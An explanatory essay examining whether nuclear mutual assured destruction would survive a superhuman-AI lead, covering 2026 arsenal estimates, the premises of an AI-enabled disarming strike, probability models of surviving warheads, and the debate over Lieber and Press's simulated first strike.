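# Whether Nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction Survives Among Powers With Superhuman AI

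## What mutual assured destruction is and what keeps it in place

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can inflict unacceptable damage on the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack. Many strategists credit it with the caution that the United States and the Soviet Union showed each other during the Cold War. It still holds between the United States and Russia, but it is less clear whether it holds between the United States and China. MAD depends on technical facts that can change, such as how well a submarine can hide or how fast a missile can leave its silo. The prospect of superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, including weapons research and engineering, has therefore reopened the question of whether MAD will last, which had looked settled.

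A first strike is the nuclear attack that opens a nuclear war. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by the state that was attacked, and it is secure if the attacker cannot prevent it. Counterforce targeting aims at an enemy's weapons, while countervalue targeting aims at its cities and economy. A state that strikes first and hopes to survive retaliation has to target the weapons its rival would use to retaliate. A disarming strike is therefore a counterforce attack, meant to destroy or block nearly all of a rival's means of retaliation. An old term for a completely successful one is a "splendid first strike". Because many of the attacker's silos may already be empty, the victim's threat may rest largely on the damage it could do to cities. How much damage counts as unacceptable is a disputed political judgement.

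MAD is hard to escape because the retaliation an attacker faces depends on how many warheads survive its strike, not on the percentage it destroys. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that Russia had about 1,796 warheads on long-range missiles or at bomber bases in January 2026. An attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave about 90. Destroying the same share of China's whole stockpile of about 620 would leave about 31.

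MAD in this sense is a situation that two states can be in whatever their governments think of it. The phrase also names a policy of accepting that one's own population is exposed and building only what retaliation requires. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, used "assured destruction" as a yardstick for the size of American forces, and in 1972 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which is about as near as they came to adopting the policy together. But American planners went on aiming at Soviet weapons, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes US targeting strategy as still focused on holding nuclear and other military targets at risk. China's declared policy, by contrast, is never to use nuclear weapons first, and the Center for Arms Control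 and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, summarises its aim as "assured retaliation". A government that rejects MAD as a policy remains in it as a condition unless it becomes able to stop the other side's retaliation.

Having nuclear weapons is not enough to create mutual assured destruction. China tested its first weapon in 1964, but its first missile able to reach the continental United States, the DF-5, entered service only in 1981.

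### How nuclear forces survive

States keep their long-range weapons on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Land-based missiles are either in silos or on vehicles, and the two types survive by such different means that it makes sense to treat them separately.

A silo is a reinforced underground tube in a fixed location that any rival with satellites knows. Its missile can survive an attack because the silo can withstand anything but a close hit, or because the missile is launched before the warhead lands. Spacing silos apart also helps protect them. Since 2020 China has been building three fields in its northern deserts with a total of 320 silos, each about three kilometres from the next, far enough that an attacker would presumably need at least one warhead for each. The US Defense Department believes that China has loaded more than 100 of them, but Kristensen and colleagues searched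 commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading. An attacker who cannot tell which silos hold missiles has to target all 320.

Silos also absorb an attacker's warheads, a role that Popular Science's *A snapshot of the world's nuclear weapons* calls a "missile sink". The 400 American silo missiles carry one warhead each, so an attacker who assigns two warheads to every silo uses 800 to destroy 400. Russia's SS-18 is a much better target. It can carry ten warheads, and FAS thinks it now carries five, so one accurate hit would destroy five. Kristensen and Korda note that missiles with many warheads also give an attacker this advantage, since one missile can threaten up to ten silos, and that leaders who have such valuable but vulnerable missiles may feel pressure to fire them early in a crisis.

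A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a nuclear missile. Unlike a silo, it has little protection against a nearby explosion, so it survives by moving and hiding. China keeps launchers in tunnels scattered over large mountain areas, and Kristensen and colleagues conclude from this that even a large nuclear adversary could not prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles. Their judgement is about present conditions, and they give no calculation to support it. Better tracking would undermine this kind of judgement first.

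Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) are even better concealed. They carry long-range nuclear missiles, run on nuclear power and can stay under water for months. A navy may send them into the open ocean or keep them in a bastion, a defended sea area near home. A hidden submarine does not need to fire quickly, so a government that trusts its submarines to stay hidden can wait to see whether a doubtful warning of attack is real.

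Of the nuclear forces, bombers are the easiest to destroy on the ground. They survive only if they have scattered to many airfields or if crews on alert can take off before the attack arrives. Their advantage is that a leader can call them back after takeoff. An attack much smaller than a nuclear strike can destroy parked bombers. Ukrainian drones probably destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 bombers in June 2025, according to the notes to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), and Russia spread significant numbers of its bombers over three other bases during that year.

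### Launch on warning and the command system

Launch on warning means firing retaliatory missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive. Satellites detect the heat of its engines within a minute or two, ground radars pick it up later, and both Russia and the United States want the two methods to agree before anyone authorises a reply. That leaves only minutes to decide, and missiles cannot be recalled after launch. The advantage is that silo-based missiles can retaliate without having to survive the attack. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Russia's published 2024 deterrence policy lists reliable data on an incoming ballistic missile launch among the conditions for nuclear use. China seems to be moving the same way. The US Defense Department says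 that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. In a Chinese exercise in November 2021, an umpire told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch. Kristensen and colleagues caution against inferring a formal change of posture from this. They argue that fast launch drills could equally serve a force that plans to disperse in a crisis, and nobody has said whether the battalion was nuclear.

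None of these weapons can be launched in retaliation without an order. A state's nuclear command system consists of the sensors, command posts, people and communications it uses to detect a nuclear attack and order a launch. In Russia, three men (the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff) are thought to hold the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use, and an order from the president needs the signature of one of the other two. Russia also keeps three missiles that carry transmitters instead of warheads, as a back-up way to send launch codes. In China, the authority lies with the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body, and analysts describe six stages between everyday readiness and a formal launch order. A command system has to ensure that weapons fire when the leadership wants it and never otherwise, and these two aims conflict. Concentrating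 authority in a few people guards against an unauthorised launch but gives an attacker fewer people to target. An attack on leaders and command posts meant to prevent a retaliatory order is called decapitation. It might leave a state with intact missiles that nobody could legitimately fire.

### The arsenals in 2026

The best public warhead counts come from one small group of FAS analysts, who publish them in both the SIPRI yearbook and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The table below gives the warheads assigned to each kind of force, with the number on missiles or at bomber bases in brackets. For China, the analysts guess that about 34 warheads in total are on missiles or at bomber bases, but they don't break that figure down by force.

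| | Silos | Mobile launchers | Submarines | Bombers | Whole stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 (400) | none | 1,895 (970) | 805 (300) | 3,700 (1,770) |
| Russia | 534 (334) | 558 (558) | 928 (704) | 586 (200) | 4,400 (1,796) |
| China | 221 | 288 | 72 | 20 | 620 (about 34) |

The rows add up to less than the whole stockpile because they leave out about 1,794 shorter-range Russian weapons, 200 American bombs for fighter aircraft, and about 19 Chinese warheads for missiles not yet in service. About 100 of the American bombs are deployed at bases in Europe, which also explains the gap in the deployed figures.

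The United States, Russia and China have very different numbers of launchers. The United States has 400 missiles in silos, 14 submarines and 65 nuclear-capable bombers. The rows of the Russian table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists add up to 126 silo missiles and 198 mobile ones, alongside 13 submarines and 60 bombers. The table in the Bulletin's *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) comes to 343 silos, many of them perhaps empty, 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and 300 for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. FAS assumes that about a third of the DF-26s have a nuclear role, and these account for 100 of the 288 warheads listed for China's mobile launchers.

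These figures are estimates based on satellite images, parades, budgets and official remarks, and the Chinese ones are the least certain. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile above 600 warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues can reach that number only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, where they have seen little loading.

Even so, the table shows that the three states rely on different ways of hiding their weapons. Of the American warheads deployed on long-range forces, 58 per cent are on submarines and none are on mobile launchers. Almost half of China's stockpile is assigned to mobile launchers and about an eighth to submarines. Russia's warheads are spread more evenly. A breakthrough in finding submarines would therefore threaten the American deterrent far more than the Chinese one, while a breakthrough in tracking vehicles would threaten China's far more.

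Some nuclear powers have only one kind of force. Britain has relied only on submarines since 1998. It has four, one of which is always in overhaul, and a stockpile of about 225 warheads. It plans to have aircraft that can once again carry American nuclear bombs from the early 2030s, but those bombs would stay in American custody. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and no operational submarine missiles, and the forces that Kristensen and Korda list for it are all land-based. France comes close to having one kind of force, with 240 of its 290 warheads assigned to submarines and the other 50 to aircraft.

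### What a surprise attack would find

An arsenal count includes every nuclear weapon a state owns, but after a surprise attack the state could retaliate only with those that were out of the attacker's reach that day, a much smaller force.

Britain is the clearest case, because its practice is public. One submarine is at sea at any time, carrying about 40 warheads, 18 per cent of the stockpile. Delays in refitting the ageing boats have stretched patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to 150 or 200 in recent years. If an enemy could find and sink the submarine on patrol, the rest of Britain's warheads would be within its reach.

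The American margin is far wider. Kristensen and Korda estimate that two of the 14 boats are in long-term maintenance at any given time, with another one or two often in shorter maintenance. That leaves ten or eleven with missiles aboard, some of them in port between patrols. The 970 deployed submarine warheads work out to about 80 to 100 for each boat that carries them. A single American submarine on patrol thus has more warheads than the FAS analysts assign to China's entire submarine fleet.

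Satellite images from 8 March 2026 show all six of that fleet's submarines in port, four at their base on Hainan island and two at a shipyard in the north. US officials have said privately that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry nuclear warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi Jinping, in the middle of a purge of his generals, would hand warheads to the military in ordinary times. They think nearly all Chinese warheads are stored away from the missiles, many in a central depot in the Qinling mountains.

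Mobile launchers also spend most of peacetime in garrison, in buildings whose locations are known. The FAS analysts estimate the number of DF-41s, China's newest widely deployed mobile missile, partly by counting garages at the missile's bases. Bombers add little, since Russia and the United States normally store the weapons at the airfield, off the aircraft. The forces ready in peacetime are mostly silo missiles and some of the submarines. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert worldwide, nearly all of them Russian or American. The warheads in silos can escape an attack only if someone decides in time to launch them.

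Kristensen and colleagues argue that a nuclear attack on China would probably follow weeks of tension or a conventional war, which would give crews time to mount the warheads and scatter the launchers. That seems right for most ways a nuclear war might start, but it doesn't fit well when an attacker has prepared a disarming strike and can choose its date. Dispersal also takes time and shows up on satellite images, and a rival may have trouble telling whether the launchers are being hidden or prepared to fire.

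## The argument that AI could end it, premise by premise

An attacker that has prepared in secret and picked its own date still has to defeat every part of its rival's force on that one day. Several writers think that a large enough lead in AI could make this possible. They mostly tell it as a story about future technologies, but the argument is easier to judge as a chain of premises:

1. To retaliate, a state needs weapons that survive the attack, an order that reaches them, and missiles that get through the attacker's defences.
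2. AI could let an attacker find and destroy nearly all of the weapons.
3. AI could let the attacker delay the order and intercept most of the missiles that remained.
4. The threatened state could not repair its position in time.
5. The leading state would be willing to strike, or could credibly threaten to.

If all five premises are true, MAD ends for that pair of states, because the leader could destroy its rival without being destroyed in return.

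The conclusion applies to a specific pair of states because an AI lead is relative to a rival. Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks only the United States and China could plausibly attempt a disarming strike. He treats Russia, which has no significant AI industry, mainly as a possible victim. Allies complicate the argument, since a Chinese attack on the United States might also bring in the British and French arsenals. The argument also changes if the two states have equally good AI. Each might repair its weaknesses as fast as the other exposed them. Or each might become able to disarm the other by striking first, which would probably be worse, since both would be afraid to wait.

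### What retaliation requires

Premise 1 is close to a definition of a second strike, and nobody in this dispute rejects it. It matters because it limits the ways out of MAD. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about the question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They described three ways out in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A state could destroy a rival's whole arsenal in a splendid first strike. It could disable the command networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences strong enough that the rival's threat to retaliate was no longer credible.

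The phrase "missiles that get through" is a little too narrow. Winter-Levy points out that even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a weapon, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe a more extreme threat that missile defence could not counter: a weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile where it stood, using enough weapons to damage the world's climate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) A state would turn to such measures only once it feared for its ordinary deterrent, so they matter mostly for premise 4.

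### How the premises trade off

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) divides the attacker's task into six requirements. The attacker must suppress launch on warning, find and destroy submarines, find and destroy mobile launchers, destroy all silos, defend against surviving missiles, and overcome the nuclear taboo, meaning leaders' deep reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Submarines, launchers and silos come under premise 2, launch on warning and missile defence under premise 3, and the taboo under premise 5.

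Pimpale writes that the attacker has to meet all six at the same time. That is too strict by his own account, because he also says that better missile defence allows a less thorough strike. The number of warheads that land on the attacker is roughly

landed = N × s × g × t

where N is the number of warheads the victim has ready, s is the share that survives the strike, g is the share of survivors that fire before the attacker finds them, and t is the share of those that get past the defences. Only the product matters to the attacker, so a poor result on one term can be offset by a good result on another.

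Russia has 1,796 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. If an attacker would accept five of them landing and its strike destroyed 90 per cent, its defences would have to stop 97 per cent of the rest. If the strike destroyed 95 per cent, the defences would have to stop 94 per cent, and if it destroyed 99 per cent, only 72 per cent. These figures illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates of what any real system can do. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack on command systems might be useful mainly for buying time to track submarines and mobile launchers. If the attacker in the 95 per cent case used that time to find and destroy half of the surviving weapons, its defences would have to stop 89 per cent of the remainder instead of 94.

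The timing of an attack also changes what it requires. A peacetime attack would catch the mobile launchers in garrison, so Pimpale reduces it to two hard tasks: finding the few submarines at sea and hitting everything else before anyone can order a reply. The attacker would need to track moving launchers only if the victim were already on alert.

Premise 5 involves the same tradeoff, because the figure of five in the example above was a leader's choice. A leader who would accept the loss of a city or two can attack with a less capable force than one who would accept no losses. Accurate low-yield weapons might also lower the political barrier to attacking by killing far fewer people in the country attacked.

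The argument is stronger than a chain of four independent premises, which would have only a 24 per cent chance of holding if each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true. Better missile defence can make up for failing to find some of the enemy's nuclear weapons, and a large AI lead would make all four premises more likely together.

The formula also makes the attacker's position look better than it is. Warheads survive in batches. Russia's 704 deployed submarine warheads average about 54 for each of its 13 boats, so if the attacker missed one submarine, its defences would have to stop about nine in ten of that boat's warheads to stay within the allowance of five. Errors are likely to come in batches too, because a decoy or a style of camouflage that fools the attacker's AI once will probably fool it again, and the attacker cannot rehearse the strike to find out.

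### What superhuman AI adds

Ordinary military AI mostly sorts data. It can find a launcher in satellite images faster than an analyst can, or combine faint signals from many sensors. Even these abilities concerned Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), which grew out of their workshops with nuclear and AI experts, concluded that AI could strain nuclear stability by 2040 even if technical progress was modest. They worried less that a disarming strike would work than that states would come to fear one. *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) argues that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon.

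Superhuman AI would also do the research. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers. He thinks they could fit a century of military technology into less than a decade. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to undersea sensing. If AI made progress in sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would have advanced by about a century by 2040. The last of the twelve new Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already have reached a level otherwise expected some fifty years after that boat retired.

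Pruet and colleagues work at OpenAI, which has an interest in AI seeming this important, but they present the case as a thought experiment and say that nobody can yet soundly project AI's effect on science. Pimpale notes that even infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up a project once people could not run the experiments fast enough. A new way of finding submarines, for example, would have to be tested at sea against submarines.

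Cheaper manufacture matters because of the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. The defender loses the exchange at those prices, but would win it if AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile.

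Pimpale's example has the interceptor's cost falling a hundredfold, but he thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. He supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 or 22. If AI made both free, the companies would still spend a third to a half of what they spend now. A tenfold cut would also require removing most of the cost of building things. Some of that cost might well go, since Pimpale points out that a star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. But his evidence supports a twofold or threefold fall much better than a tenfold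 one.

AI might also lead to inventions that nobody can list in advance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, leave room for "unknown unknowns" among the superweapons that AI might make possible, and Aschenbrenner mentions a way of remotely deactivating every nuclear weapon. Pruet and colleagues point out that many of the most important disruptions, such as quantum algorithms for breaking encryption, came as a surprise. The possibility of surprise therefore deserves some weight, but it is a poor basis for confidence that any particular deterrent will fail. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to assume AIs so powerful that nothing is too difficult for them.

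The argument has two versions, which need different kinds of AI. Pimpale's version relies on known technologies that are too expensive today. Its leading AIs automate office work and most programming and work around the clock, but they need not be superintelligent. Aschenbrenner's version relies on new discoveries as well as cheap production. The difference matters for premise 4 because rivals can see a vast satellite constellation or a field of interceptors being built. Winter-Levy expects them to have more time to respond to that than to a sudden improvement in how a state processes intelligence it already collects, which they might never notice.

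### Who accepts which premise

The table places the main writers on the four premises they disagree about.

| Premise | Accept it, given a large AI lead | Doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Find and destroy nearly all the weapons | Aschenbrenner, Pimpale | Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Goldstein and Salib (unsure), Geist |
| 3. Delay the order and intercept the rest | Aschenbrenner, Pimpale | Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Goldstein and Salib (unsure) |
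| 4. No time to repair | Aschenbrenner, Pimpale | Winter-Levy and Lalwani (unless progress is very fast), Goldstein and Salib |
| 5. Willing to strike or able to threaten | Pimpale, Goldstein and Salib (as a threat) | Winter-Levy and Lalwani |

Aschenbrenner goes furthest. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would probably be enough to destroy a rival's deterrent without significant casualties, and that a lead of months might be. His main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. This is good evidence about conventional war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition could win without destroying every tank. He also cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders intercepted "99%". At that rate three missiles would still get through, which would be much worse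 if they were nuclear.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish "subnuclear dominance", an overwhelming advantage in everything short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance. Aschenbrenner treats the two as one. Their argument doesn't require all five premises to be true, because it concerns what rivals would do if they could not rule out a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib make a similar distinction. If deterrence holds, they expect the country with AGI to win proxy wars and push its rivals out of contested regions, but not to invade a nuclear power. If deterrence fails, they think that country could dictate terms to the rest of the world. They are unsure whether deterrence will hold. Nuclear weapons are simple, old devices that hackers cannot reach directly over a network, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack.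 They also expect states to harden their arsenals as the danger becomes clear.

Geist's doubts about premise 2 are notable because he helped to raise the alarm in 2018. He has since argued that AI may help the hiding side more than the searching side, by acting as a "fog of war machine". *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, repeats the phrase. According to Winter-Levy, Geist also thinks that some of the search problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI. If so, no AI lead would be long enough to solve them. Winter-Levy says he himself might not go that far.

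Winter-Levy and Lalwani have doubts about every route, but much of their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about speed. Winter-Levy expects dangerous windows to open whenever AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. Lalwani says that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, "could really change the calculus". Speed is also important in Pimpale's estimates. He expects a leader to need two to five years to break out after gaining a sufficient lead, and he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Unless that lead grew a great deal, China would have similar AI long before the United States could break out. Pimpale thinks it might grow, because better AI speeds up the development of the next AI.

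On premise 5, Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, let alone order a strike on that basis. Pimpale answers that the leading power might never have to fire. It could build the capability in the open and let its rival conclude that resistance was hopeless, though this would give the rival's engineers time to work on countermeasures.

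## How many surviving weapons are enough to deter

Whether the leading power fires its weapons or only threatens to, its advantage depends on how many warheads it would have to expect in return. The earlier formula for this becomes simpler if one number covers every warhead destroyed before launch, whether in the first strike or in the hunt that follows. Let N be the number of warheads the victim has, p the chance that the attacker destroys any one of them before launch, and d the chance that its defences stop one that gets away. Then

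expected warheads arriving = N × (1 − p) × (1 − d)

An attacker that destroys 95 per cent of a 300-warhead force and has no defences should expect 15 warheads to arrive. If it destroys 99 per cent and intercepts 70 per cent of the rest, the expected number falls to 0.9. An AI lead could help the attacker by raising the share it destroys, the share it intercepts, or both.

Even if fewer than one warhead gets through on average, the attacker has a 59 per cent chance of being hit by at least one. Each of the 300 warheads has a 0.3 per cent chance of getting through, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.997 to the power of 300, or 41 per cent. With the same defences, an attacker that wanted a 99 per cent chance of escaping untouched could miss only about one warhead in 9,000. Confirming a failure rate that low would take tens of thousands of realistic trials against the rival's actual forces.

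### Batches and shared errors

The 59 per cent figure is right only if each warhead's survival is independent of the others', but warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. Suppose the victim has four submarines at sea with 75 warheads each, and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each one. On average 15 warheads still survive, but there is an 81 per cent chance that the attacker sinks all four submarines and a 19 per cent chance that at least one escapes with all 75 of its warheads.

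The boats may also survive or be lost together, because if an attacker used one AI model to search for all four, any error in the model about how a quiet boat sounds would affect every search. In the extreme case the method works on every boat or on none, so a 95 per cent chance of success leaves a 5 per cent chance that all 300 warheads survive. If the four searches were independent, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of all four boats escaping would be about six in a million.

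| How the 300 warheads' fates are linked | Average surviving | Chance that none survive | What survives otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each warhead independent | 15 | about 2 in 10 million | usually 8 to 22 |
| Four submarines, independent of each other | 15 | 81% | 75, rarely 150 or more |
| One method that works on everything or nothing | 15 | 95% | all 300 |

When warheads survive or are destroyed together, a first strike is more likely to destroy them all, but a failed strike leaves far more of them. The average number of survivors doesn't show either effect, so a cautious leader and a risk-taking one could draw opposite conclusions from the same average of 15. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single boat that escaped would probably rule out any meaningful victory.

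The attacker also has to estimate p, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose an AI system estimates p at 99 per cent, but the country's leaders think there is a one in ten chance that the true figure is 50 per cent. Without defences, they should expect 17.7 warheads to arrive (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 150), and 15 of those come from the possibility of error. If engineers improved the system until its estimate reached 99.9 per cent, but the leaders' doubts stayed the same, the expected number would fall by less than three. These leaders would gain much more from a good reason to trust their current search method than from a better one.

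### A simulated strike on Russia

The best-known published calculation of this kind appears in *The End of MAD* (2006), by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They argued that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", meaning that it could conceivably destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear arsenal in a first strike. American weapons had steadily improved since the Cold War, while Russia's had decayed and China's had modernised slowly. By their count, Russia had 39 per cent fewer long-range bombers, 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer ballistic missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days.

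Lieber and Press simulated a surprise attack on Russia at its peacetime level of alert. In the simulation, Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers sat on a few runways and its mobile missiles were in garrison, while the United States had readied its whole force without Russia noticing. The attack sent 2,890 warheads at 799 targets. Lieber and Press assumed that Russia could not launch anything before the first wave landed. They varied the reliability and accuracy of the American weapons to test how much the result depended on them, and concluded that the strike had a reasonable chance of destroying every Russian long-range launcher. They also wrote that a strike on an alerted Russian force would probably fail.

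The 2,890 warheads amount to between three and four per target, enough to leave few survivors. By a rough calculation, if an attacker sent four warheads to each of the 799 targets and each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, one or two targets would survive on average. At 90 per cent, the average would fall below a tenth of a target. Extra warheads compensate well for missiles that fail at random, but they don't help when a launcher isn't where the attacker thinks it is.

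Much of the criticism concerned that second kind of failure. In *Open to question* (2006), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, accepted that Russia might soon have as few as 150 land-based missiles but wrote that about half of them would probably be mobile. Very little was known about how often the mobile missiles left their bases. He wrote that the rate was plausibly low but that it was a stretch to assume it was zero. He also disputed that the force was decaying, noting that only one of 15 flight tests of Russia's new Topol-M missile had failed. He called it impossible that Russian leaders would learn of such an attack only when the warheads exploded.

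In *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, and Chen Yali, a journalist, agreed that Russia probably could not launch in time, because the accurate Trident missiles that American submarines had carried since 1992 could reach Russian silos faster than Russia could decide and fire. The assumption was therefore reasonable as a best estimate. But the margin was between seconds and a few minutes, and they thought it would be foolhardy for an American leader to rely on it. A leader contemplating the attack has to consider unlikely values of each input as well as the most likely value, which is all a model may use.

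The Pentagon also objected. Its response to a shorter version of the article, collected with others in *Nuclear Exchange* (Flory, Payne and colleagues, 2006), complained of "so many errors". According to Blair and Chen, the Pentagon mainly disputed the claim that Washington wanted a first-strike capability at all. A Russian commentary, WPS's *A Nuclear Storm in a Teacup*, called the mathematical methods standard but objected to the political conclusions.

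Academic critics made their case in an exchange of letters, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007). James Wirtz, of the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote that the assumptions decided the outcome, because supposing that Russia is asleep and cannot launch guarantees the United States a disarming first strike. He added that the simulated attack spared Russia's command posts, which might have let survivors organize a ragged retaliation. Lieber and Press answered that none of the letter writers had challenged their finding that a disarming strike was possible. That is fair, but it does not resolve Podvig's and Blair's doubts about the inputs.

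Lieber and Press's forecast that the balance would keep shifting towards the United States has held up poorly. One of the letter writers, Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp, put China's arsenal at 80 to 130 warheads, of which only 30 could reach another continent, and expected China to do little about it. China now has about 620 warheads. Lieber and Press had warned that American improvements might provoke a Chinese build-up, and that warning has proved more accurate than Sauer's expectation, although the build-up alone doesn't prove its motive.

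### How much damage is unacceptable

Deciding whether a given number of arriving warheads would deter requires a separate judgment. Robert McNamara tried to set a standard in 1965, when he told Congress that American forces should be able, after absorbing a Soviet attack, to kill a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered this to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of the industry, which still meant some 50 to 60 million deaths. These figures were based largely on the point at which more American warheads would do little extra damage, rather than on evidence of what Soviet leaders feared. Pentagon analysts estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the population and destroy about three-quarters of the industry, and that 800 would raise the deaths to about 39 per cent and add almost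 nothing to the industrial damage.

Other people have named far smaller numbers. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told President Eisenhower that "eight bombs" would put an end to the United Kingdom, according to *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (Craig and Amadae, 2021), a review of a book by Lieber and Press. A large country can absorb more. Wirtz cites a 1986 estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed at American cities to kill as many people as possible, would promptly kill 25 to 66 million. At the same rate per warhead, the 15 surviving warheads in the first example above would kill roughly 4 to 10 million, and probably more, since the first warheads would go to the largest cities.

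Craig and Amadae describe how Lieber and Press sort American thinking about how much is enough into four theories. Under existential deterrence, the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation is enough. Minimum deterrence requires a small force with a real chance of retaliating. Assured retaliation requires a reply that is certain to come, and assured destruction requires one that would wreck the attacker's society. Lieber and Press estimate that the Soviet Union had an existential deterrent from 1950, a minimum deterrent from 1956, assured retaliation from 1962 and assured destruction from 1965.

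Robert Jervis, the political scientist most closely associated with the theory of the nuclear revolution, thought that a secure ability to retaliate changed international politics so much that any superiority beyond it meant little. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) summarises the theory's implications: victory between nuclear-armed states becomes impossible, so arms races become pointless and security is easier to achieve. Charles Glaser has argued on similar grounds that the United States gains little by trying to limit the damage China could do to it. Sauer goes furthest, arguing that "one accurate and invulnerable nuclear weapon" is a sufficient second strike because he can hardly imagine a stake worth losing a major American city.

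The damage-limitation school replies that a country that has lost two cities is in a very different position from one that has lost twenty. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, made the point in 1960 with a table of possible post-war conditions, from 2 million dead and a year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of it. If those outcomes differ, a government has reason to reduce the damage even when it cannot prevent all of it. American war plans followed this logic for decades. Blair and Chen report that planners sorted Soviet targets into four groups (nuclear weapons, conventional forces, the industries that supplied the war effort, and leaders) and had to be able to destroy 70 to 90 per cent of each. To meet that requirement, the 1991 plan aimed 69 warheads at a single radar north of Moscow. Yet the planners generally thought a complete first strike was unachievable and expected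 Russia to keep a small force able to do unacceptable damage.

Kahn's distinction is compatible with Jervis's view of deterrence. Losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, but it may still outweigh anything a leader could gain by attacking. The decision depends on the alternative to attacking. In peacetime the alternative is that nothing happens, so even the 59 per cent chance of a single warhead makes attacking a terrible choice. In a crisis the leader may fear that the alternative is being struck first.

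Suppose the rival has N warheads, a first strike would destroy a share p of them, and missile defence would stop a share d of those launched. If the leader thinks that the rival will strike first with probability r, waiting leads on average to r × N × (1 − d) arriving warheads, while striking leads to N × (1 − p) × (1 − d). Striking therefore looks better when r is greater than 1 − p. Missile defence does not affect this threshold, because it reduces both totals by the same proportion. An attacker able to destroy 95 per cent of the rival's force would expect fewer warheads to arrive if it struck first whenever it put the chance of being attacked above 5 per cent. For an attacker able to destroy 99 per cent, the threshold would be 1 per cent. The calculation is crude because it ignores deaths in the other country and assumes that p stays the same throughout the crisis.

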